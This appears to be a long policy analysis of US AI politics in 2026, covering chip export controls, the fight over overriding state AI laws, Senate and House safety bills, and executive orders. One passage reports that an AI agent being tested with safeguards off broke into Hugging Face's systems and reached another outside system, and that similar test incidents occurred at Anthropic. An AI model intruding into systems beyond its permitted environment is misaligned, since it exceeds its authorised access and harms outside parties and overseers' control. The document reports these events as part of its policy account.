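Senators from both parties questioned Huang about chip smuggling and about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped divert Nvidia products to China, which Megaspeed denies. Senators also asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that Nvidia had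 followed the rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17.

The House's final text is dated December 8 and includes all three bills. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass the text within days and attributed the late surge of support to the bipartisan criticism of Huang. Sabatier would call the scandal an outside event that opened the way for a policy change, but it could help only because the bills were already written and had committee votes behind them.

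### Republican dissent and Nvidia's lobbying

Banks and Mast were the Republicans who opposed the administration most openly. Moolenaar also favoured tighter controls, but he praised the Commerce Department when it acted. Mast's resistance mattered because he chairs the House committee responsible for export controls. He used that position to move the bill, and his committee later released the licensing records that embarrassed the Commerce Department. But he also accommodated the administration in part. He accepted its technical help on the text, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) says that the bill would write parts of the department's H200 rule into law.

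In 2025, the Republican leaders negotiating the defence bill dropped a clause that the Senate had already approved when the White House objected to it. A year later a similar clause survived, although Trump publicly supported Huang and telephoned him twice during Huang's brief absence as chief executive. Republicans had several new reasons to keep it, including the licensing records, the smuggling investigation and an election their party had just lost. It is impossible to say which mattered most.

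Nvidia's lobbying kept new legislation from passing for a year. At the December hearing, Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act. If that figure is right, it was small beside the $2.4 billion of chips Nvidia sold to China in a single quarter. Nvidia also got the approvals it wanted from Trump for the H20 and the H200, though his officials had their own reasons for granting them. But the company could not make Beijing let the chips in or keep the bills out of the 2026 text. Banks suggested at the hearing that Huang now claimed to support the kind of measure Nvidia had fought.

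### Binding law or pressure?

By December 9, 2026, bipartisan agreement about China had put a lot of pressure on the executive branch, but Congress had not passed a statute aimed at AI chip sales. All the limits on what Nvidia could sell came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which used broad powers that Congress had delegated in 2018. A president could therefore allow chip sales to China without a vote in Congress. Biden used the delegated powers to tighten controls, and Trump used them to loosen controls on China. In June 2026, Trump's officials also applied them to an American developer's models.

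Pressure did have results. Nvidia announced on November 30 that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track its chips, which is close to what the Chip Security Act would require. The November rule on remote access also gave critics something they had wanted. The company or the department could later reverse such steps, perhaps once Congress had moved on.

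If the defence bill becomes law, its ban on Blackwell sales will constrain the president more than any other part. The ban would largely put his stated policy into law, which made it easier for Republicans to accept. Shortening it from two years to 18 months could matter because Trump would have more time in office after it ended. If the bill were signed in December 2026 and the ban took effect immediately, it would end around June 2028, leaving him about seven months rather than the few weeks left by a two-year ban. For the H200, Congress would get only notice and a chance to object.

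## The fight over state AI laws and the Senate safety talks of 2026

Supporters of chip controls could agree on China as a target, but members of Congress found it much harder to agree on rules for domestic AI developers. In July and December 2025, Republicans and Democrats stopped Congress from overriding state AI laws. In 2026, three senators tried to write a federal law that would replace some of those laws, but they could not agree on its terms.

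### How the moratorium fell

House Republicans put the moratorium into President Trump's tax-cut bill, which the Senate could pass through budget reconciliation without Democratic votes. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years without putting federal rules in their place. The White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, and Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) calls it the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta.

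A ban on state laws has no obvious effect on the federal budget, so it was vulnerable under the Byrd rule. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, got around this by tying the moratorium to federal grants for AI and broadband. The bill contained $500 million for AI deployment, but opponents warned that states that regulated AI could also lose their share of an existing $42 billion broadband programme, according to Axios. Senators with little interest in AI now had to consider internet access in their own rural counties. The parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, also scrutinised the measure more closely because of the warning.

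The opponents of preemption had little else in common. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors, who wanted to protect their states' right to legislate. More than 100 groups working for consumers and children joined them, along with trade unions, religious organisations and conservative commentators. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene and members of the right-wing Freedom Caucus spoke out. AI safety groups wanted states to remain free to regulate frontier models. Most large AI companies supported preemption, but *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against it.

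Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the clause's loudest critic in her party. Two days before the vote, she agreed with Cruz on a weaker version, which cut the pause to five years and made exceptions for laws protecting children and performers. Advocacy groups quickly pointed out that the exceptions would not cover a state law that placed an undue burden on AI systems, so Tennessee might still lose its protections for children and artists. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in trying to delete the whole clause.

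To delete the moratorium, opponents needed only a simple majority, which the Senate's 47 Democrats could reach with four Republicans. The vote was 99 to 1, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. That margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove his own clause, as did Mike Rounds, who had supported the idea in May. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the moratorium was going to fail, and its remaining supporters had no reason to go on record for an unpopular measure.

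*Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributes the defeat to disagreements among Republicans, even within the same faction. Democrats supplied most of the votes needed, but Republicans decided the outcome.

The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, made a second attempt that autumn through the annual defence bill, and Trump endorsed it. Opponents could not count on a public vote to remove the clause this time, so they had to convince party leaders that including it would endanger the bill. In early December, Scalise conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for the clause.

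Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* describes much the same alliance as in July, ranging from child-safety groups and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon to AI safety advocates and Senator Bernie Sanders. The members were united in opposing a blanket ban on state rules without a strong federal alternative. The alliance was easy to hold together while the industry's allies offered no alternative, but a serious federal proposal could divide it, because the members had never agreed on what federal rules should contain.

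Blackburn had objected to losing Tennessee's protections with nothing in return, but she was willing to trade them for national ones. By July 2026 she was promoting a package that would override some state AI laws in return for federal protections for children online and for artists whose voices or faces AI systems copy. According to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026), she and Cruz discussed the package with Trump at the White House on July 20 but did not get his final endorsement.

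### The argument for one national rule

Industry groups usually object to the cost of complying with different state laws. After the July 2025 vote, Michael Petricone of the Consumer Technology Association told Axios that start-ups would have to navigate a "chaotic patchwork of state laws". Doug Kelly, of the Meta-backed American Edge Project, said that China would benefit. A small company that sells hiring software in 30 states would have a real problem if each state required a different bias test.

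The cost argument is weaker for frontier models, because few companies make them and those companies can afford lawyers. Many differences between state laws are also easy to handle. If one state gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident and another gives three, the developer can satisfy both by reporting within three days. The patchwork would be a more serious obstacle if states made contradictory demands, for example if one required a developer to publish test results that another required it to keep secret.

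There are better reasons to regulate frontier models nationally. A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so California can in effect set terms for Texans, who don't elect its legislature. The federal government also has classified intelligence, nuclear laboratories and the testers at CAISI, which no state can match. Representative Lori Trahan's office argued similarly for the draft law she released with Jay Obernolte, saying that transparency, audits and whistleblower protection would work better at the federal level. State attorneys general would still help enforce these requirements.

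But these reasons to pass a good federal law do not justify suspending state laws before one exists. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that state legislators had protected the public for two decades while Congress stalled. He also warned that a federal law could turn the current minimum into a maximum, since states could not respond to new dangers that appeared after Congress acted. A sunset date or an agency with power to update the rules would partly address that objection.

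OpenAI had changed its request by June 2026. According to Semafor, it now promoted what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would base a national law on existing state measures, including a relatively strong one in Illinois. Companies were growing impatient because states were acting before Congress could override them. The industry was now willing to accept federal rules in exchange for preemption, which gave negotiators in both parties something to bargain with.

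### What made the talks urgent

The White House published its own legislative framework in March 2026. Kratsios said he wanted Congress to send the president a bill that year, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026). Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said she was "committed" to a federal standard, in a statement published in AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). By early June she was less hopeful, answering "It's June" when Semafor asked whether Congress could pass something in 2026.

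On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had entered its systems but did not know who was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was its own agent, which it had been testing with some safeguards deliberately left off. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the agent also reached at least one other outside system. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own, which it attributed to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet.

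Several bills appeared in the same fortnight, but their sponsors had been working on them before the news broke. On the day of OpenAI's admission, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill on testing frontier models, using a speech he had already drafted. Obernolte and Trahan's July bill grew out of their June draft. The incidents drew more attention to such proposals and made it harder to describe loss of control as a distant possibility.

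The Senate talks also began before the event that drew wide attention to them. John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had taken an AI accountability bill through committee in the previous Congress and were building on it. Whitford (2026) reported in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* that Klobuchar said on July 30 they would advance a new bill "immediately" after the August recess. Cruz was the third negotiator.

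In early September a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that "people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) says that his resignation largely motivated the senators' bill. The Semafor story it cites, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), says only that the warning jolted some lawmakers into paying attention. Klobuchar's promise in July, before the resignation, supports Gold's version. The resignation raised expectations for a bill that was already in draft.

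Gold's sources on September 10 considered it the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027, and thought the senators might introduce it the following week. Thune controlled the Senate's schedule and Cruz controlled the committee, so two of the people who could most easily have stopped a bill were writing it. But they needed seven Democrats to reach 60 votes even if every Republican agreed, and neither the House speaker nor the president was taking part.

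### The reported terms

The senators did not publish their draft. Most of what is known about it comes from two Reuters reports based on unnamed Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described four main elements on September 11, all of them still under negotiation:

- Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. They would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.
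- The federal government could block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe.
- A company could challenge that decision in federal court.
- States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models, such as the use of a model to design nuclear or biological weapons.

A few days later, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

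A duty of care suits a fast-changing technology because Congress does not have to list the precautions. The company chooses them and must be able to defend its choice. If safety research improves, the standard of reasonable care should become stricter without a new law. But the developer makes the first judgement about its own model, and nobody may know whether the precautions were adequate until an official asks or something goes wrong. Detailed government standards are clearer in advance but can become outdated.

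The preemption clause was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. In the version Rozen described, states would lose power over some catastrophic risks, but there was no sign that they would lose their laws on children's safety or hiring. Many members of the alliance that had defeated the moratorium therefore had less to fear from this bill. It was a greater threat to those who cared most about frontier models, because it would override the state laws they had fought for.

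### Who objected, and to what

Cantwell was not part of the talks, although she had commented on the legislation. On September 9 she raised her concerns on X, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) presented them as a sign of trouble ahead. In an X post quoted by Rozen, she said a meaningful law would send the most powerful models to the national laboratories, where scientists would test whether they could help with cyberattacks or weapons. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that she also opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. She could not stop Cruz from holding a vote, but she was the committee's senior Democrat, and colleagues who did not follow AI closely were likely to adopt her position.

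Some progressives wanted much more. Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Representative Ro Khanna of California called for certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. Neither was likely to vote for a duty of care with a preemption clause, and their proposals gave other Democrats a stricter standard for judging Klobuchar's compromise.

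On the Republican side, Speaker Mike Johnson said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, adding that the government already had great power over the companies. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told reporters he did not see a solution that would get a vote, and mentioned how little time was left. The House planned to sit for one week before the November 3 election, and the Senate for three.

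OpenAI was urging Congress to act quickly. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked for "meaningful action over policy perfection". This support helped the negotiators because it weakened the claim that regulation would ruin the industry. But it also made people who thought a law acceptable to OpenAI would be too weak more suspicious.

Twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to Thune, the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and the rest of the Senate on September 16. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they demanded at a minimum that the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards, that independent audits of models be mandatory, and that Congress leave states free to go further than the federal rules.

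The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, signed the letter alongside Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. Most of the other signatories were consumer, democracy or AI safety groups with more allies among Democrats. No attorneys general or Republican governors signed, though both had been important in 2025. The letter also committed its signatories to positions on standards, audits and state power, whereas the earlier alliance had only needed to agree to oppose the moratorium.

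### Which terms could not be reconciled

The table shows the terms each participant publicly set or reportedly sought between March and October 2026. These opening minimums may not have been final, because people often give up demands at the end of a negotiation.

| Participant | Tests and standards | Power to stop a release | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz | Federal law on catastrophic risks, especially biological and nuclear ones | A role for independent judges | Federal law must deal with the patchwork |
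| Klobuchar | Developers must work with government experts to test models | Under negotiation | Under negotiation |
| Cantwell | Strong federal standards and independent tests | No stated minimum | No preemption if the federal standard is weak |
| Warner and Schatz | Binding standards from a board in the Commerce Department | Access for the board 45 days before release | No preemption terms that satisfied Cruz |
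| Signatories of the September 16 letter | Government-set standards and mandatory independent audits | No stated minimum | States must be free to go further |
| OpenAI | Mandatory national requirements | No stated minimum | A national law built on state laws |
| Anthropic | Public disclosure of risks | No ongoing injunction power for the Commerce Department | Preemption of frontier AI laws in its October draft |
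| Johnson and Trump | Companies regulate themselves | Existing federal powers are enough | Preemption |

The demands on state law were the hardest to reconcile. Cruz wanted federal law to limit what states could do about advanced AI, while the letter's signatories wanted states to be able to add stricter rules. No wording could give both sides what they asked for on the same risk. A strong enough federal standard could have met Cantwell's condition, however. The negotiators could have won her support without that of the advocacy groups, but only by strengthening the bill in ways that would have lost Republican votes.

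The dispute over standards was easier to resolve. Congress could have imposed a duty of care immediately and told an agency to set minimum tests later. A compromise on court review was also possible. For example, Congress could have let the Commerce Department block a model for 30 days, after which the model could go on sale unless a judge extended the order.

Johnson and Trump objected to any binding law, not to particular terms. If they continued to do so, the senators could agree on every clause and still fail. That made each concession harder to justify. A Democrat who accepted preemption would anger allies for a bill that might never reach the House floor, and a Republican who accepted a blocking power might be defying the president without getting a law passed.

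### The stall and the AI Safety Board bill

On the day of the coalition letter, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the election was essentially gone. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent for a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control. He thought anything larger was impossible before the election and probably afterwards too. Solender reported that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote on their testing bill.

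By September 29 the talks had stopped. Cruz and Klobuchar both told Everett and Gold that the committee would not act before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated that they did not yet have a bipartisan agreement. Any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress in January.

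That same day, while Trump and technology executives were agreeing on voluntary commitments at the White House, Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill's terms. An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

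The new bill went further than the one Warner had introduced in July, under which incident reporting was voluntary. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the new bill, asked whether companies preparing enormous share offerings would put safety ahead of profit. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, also spoke in support of it.

Cruz objected, which was enough to stop Warner's bill. He said it would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he preferred a role for independent judges. He also wanted federal standards to deal with state laws, and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". His complaint about haste was reasonable, because the bill did not yet have a number and no committee had examined it. But he was in a weak position to complain about closed procedures, because he, Thune and Klobuchar had not published their own draft.

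Warner probably did not expect every senator to let a new regulator through without debate. He was running for re-election with AI at the centre of his campaign, so a recorded Republican objection was still of some use to him. The objection also made Cruz state some of his terms in public. Two days later, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner would continue. The Senate had meanwhile passed two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency.

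### The reported dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had helped oppose the 2025 moratorium, but it became an obstacle for the Senate negotiators. Punchbowl News reported that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. According to a summary in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, Anthropic wanted the law to require public disclosure of AI systems' risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power of injunction, which would let the department act repeatedly to stop a company's conduct.

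The summary is undated, but the market news alongside it is from late October. If the dispute is also from then, the senators had resumed their talks after they stalled in September. The account relies on unnamed sources, and a negotiator might find it convenient to blame a company for a disagreement among senators. But the account fits what Anthropic was proposing at the time.

Politico published a leaked draft bill on October 16 that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode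 pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

Under the senators' reported terms, the government would act first and the company could then sue, so a dangerous model might stay off the market while the judge decided. Anthropic's draft would instead require the government to sue before acting, and the model could remain available in the meantime. This difference matters most when a model can do serious damage within days.

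Anthropic had reasons to fear an unchecked executive branch. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force it to withdraw two models, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Hashim accepts that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted the company, but argues that Anthropic protected itself at the expense of public safety. He also criticises the draft for overriding state laws on frontier AI while giving the department no power to set standards for evaluators or models. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, warned that evaluators who could certify themselves would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

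After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was not precise enough and that the company would revise it. Hashim also says the draft has good provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. But the leak put one of the companies most closely associated with AI safety publicly at odds with groups that had been its allies against the moratorium.

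### The House effort and the December bills

In the House, Obernolte and Trahan publicly tried to work out a trade of federal AI rules for preemption of state laws. They released their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on June 4, 2026, with two more members from each party. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page text whose main duties would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

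Those developers would have to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to explain how they protect their models from theft and respond to serious incidents. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. In return, states could not, for three years, enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. The federal version would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

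The draft was closer to a compromise than the moratorium had been, and it split the old alliance. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to loss of control but opposed the preemption clause. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. According to *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), labour and civil liberties groups also opposed the draft, and by late June the leaders of neither chamber had backed it.

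The six sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would require independent audits and incident reports, with stricter duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte presented it as a way to give developers clear rules, and his Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin stressed that it would affect only a handful of companies. The bill would still override state laws on frontier AI. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, none of which had reached the floor.

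By early December, after the Democrats had won both chambers, the main proposals were stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a new version of the FRONTIER Act from Trahan with the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft led by Representative Don Beyer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

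| Proposal | Who would examine models | Main federal power | State laws | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Independent auditors | Enforce audits and reporting | Overrides frontier AI laws | Three Republicans, three Democrats |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards | Leaves stronger laws in place | Trahan; no Republicans |
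| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approve each advanced model before release | Leaves stronger laws in place | Schiff; no Republicans |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards and block releases | Leaves stronger laws in place | Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican |

Beyer's draft is the most ambitious. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could require companies to set limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow and to keep people in charge of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automating it. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that delay the draft's biggest problem.

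Trahan's revised bill added a power to block models and no longer overrode stronger state laws. Obernolte was not formally a sponsor, though Trahan said they were still talking. Dropping preemption may have contributed to his absence, because the bill no longer offered Republicans the national rule that Obernolte and Franklin had given as a main reason for the July version. But he might also have objected to the blocking power, and Democrats had less reason to compromise after their election victory.

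The three proposals that Hashim and colleagues counted on December 4 did not include the one Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune had discussed. None of the three had a Republican senator as a sponsor. The Democratic caucus will hold 56 Senate seats from January, so each proposal would need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 needed to end debate.

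## How positions change when the presidency changes hands

Congress has never passed a law on testing frontier models, so presidents have set the policy, mostly by executive order. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main AI order in January 2025, but several programmes connected with it continued. In 2026 Trump restored part of what he had ended, and his officials then went further than Biden's had.

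### From Trump's first orders to Biden's

Trump signed his first order on AI on February 11, 2019. In it, he called American leadership in the field "of paramount importance" to economic and national security, according to GovLoop. He told agencies to prioritize AI research, share government data with researchers and help set technical standards. His second order, in December 2020, required agencies to follow nine principles for the government's own AI systems, such as accuracy and accountability, and to publish lists of the ways they used AI. Neither order imposed duties on private developers.

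Biden kept both orders. They cost industry nothing, and Congress had put related measures into the fiscal 2021 defence act. One required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, to write a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. NIST published it in January 2023.

By then the public had started using ChatGPT, and the main question was what obligations the companies developing such models had to the government. Biden first asked for voluntary commitments, and in July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to have their own staff and outsiders test new models before release.

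On October 30, 2023, President Biden added compulsory reporting through *Executive Order 14110*, which begins by saying that AI holds potential "for both promise and peril". He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Officials could learn from these reports that a model was dangerous, but the order did not let them stop its release.

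The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute two days later and placed it within NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their new models before and after release. These agreements were voluntary. The institute also had no basis in law, because the full Senate never voted on Maria Cantwell's bill to authorize it.

### What Trump ended in 2025

The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025). MeriTalk's *White House Aims for AI Action Plan Within 6 Months* notes that agencies also had to identify actions they had taken under Biden's order that might need to be reversed.

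The reporting requirement ended immediately. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule on it in September 2024 but had not finished the rule before Biden left office. Yet both presidents' orders used the same legal definition of AI, which came from the fiscal 2021 defence act that Congress passed over Trump's veto.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, by agreement with their developers. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign models and to resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

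The AI Action Plan followed in July. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as a call to remove "onerous regulations", but the plan also put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks and recommended research on how to understand and control AI systems, both of which a Biden official could have proposed. That December, after Congress had twice refused to override state AI laws, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

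### The reversals of 2026

The administration changed course in the spring of 2026 under the same president. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding software flaws. On May 5 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that put rapid innovation first. CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the shift built on work that Biden's officials had begun.

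Officials also drafted an order on early access to models. Trump at first delayed it because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). An earlier proposal would have had companies provide access 90 days before release. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that the White House cut the period to 30 days and made few other substantive changes.

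Trump signed the order on June 2. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the policy works as follows:

- Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
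- Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
- The government and the developer choose together which partners get early access, so that those partners can fix their own systems first.

Biden had made reporting compulsory without asking for access to the models. Trump asked for access but left compliance voluntary. His test for which models qualified also covered fewer risks, since a model that was poor at hacking would not qualify even if it could help someone make a pathogen. However, the test measured what a model could do, which is a better guide to danger than the amount of computing used to train it.

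Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within a day. According to the company, the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that models already on the market posed the same risk.

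Just Security recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the directive by taking his concerns to the White House. Jassy had served on NSCAI, and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic. If the report is right, his warning did more to take a model off the market than any of the government's formal testing arrangements.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. On June 26 Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited access to its new GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes "recurring flip-flopping". Lawfare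 says this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Critics on the right and the left reached similar conclusions. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the conservative-leaning R Street Institute, argues that the directive was the compulsory pre-release approval that Trump's order had disclaimed. The Center for American Progress calls the new system "voluntary" in name only. They are right about the practical effect, since a company that has seen a rival lose its products for 18 days will hesitate to refuse an invitation to share a model. But the directive did not violate the order. Trump had written only that the section on frontier models did not authorise compulsory licensing, and he had left agencies' existing powers in place, including the Commerce Department's control of exports.

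The July incidents, including the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, added to the pressure on the White House. Fortune (2026) reported that officials reviewed the still-secret voluntary framework with companies on August 4. On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, X and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) lists its four parts: each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, assign an internal team to check that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to assess the same controls, and have independent board members oversee the results.

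The outside audits resemble those that Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan asked Congress in May to require. But the accord has no penalties, and the auditors would judge only whether a company's controls worked as the company intended, so a company could pass with controls too weak for its model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all signed Biden's pledges in 2023, so the accord was less of a departure than it seemed at the ceremony.

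The same day, in a separate order, Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. His science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The order could not change existing statutes, which still refer to artificial intelligence. It also blurred the distinction researchers draw between ordinary software and "superintelligence", which they use for systems far more capable than people.

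Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" five days later, on October 4. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) reports that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and deal with companies and the public. This is Jay Clayton's task force, the one Cantwell and Mike Rounds addressed their letters to that autumn.

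| Measure | Introduced | What happened later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public lists of the government's own AI systems | Trump, 2020 | Both later administrations continued them | Kept |
| NIST's guide to AI risks | NIST, 2023, on Congress's instructions | The 2025 Action Plan called for revisions | Kept, with changes |
| Company pledges on testing | Biden, July 2023 | Trump signed a new accord in September 2026 | Revived |
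| Compulsory reports on the largest models | Biden, October 2023 | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 | Ended |
| AI Safety Institute | Biden, November 2023 | Lutnick made it CAISI in June 2025 | Renamed |
| Testing agreements with developers | Biden, August 2024 | CAISI renegotiated two and added three by May 2026 | Kept and extended |
| Export controls on models | Biden, January 2025 | Trump withdrew the rule in May 2025; Commerce used other export powers in June 2026 | Ended, then briefly revived |
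| CAISI's lead role in evaluating models | Trump, July 2025 | The NSA director decides which models count as covered, from June 2026 | Weakened |

### Six politicians before and after January 2025

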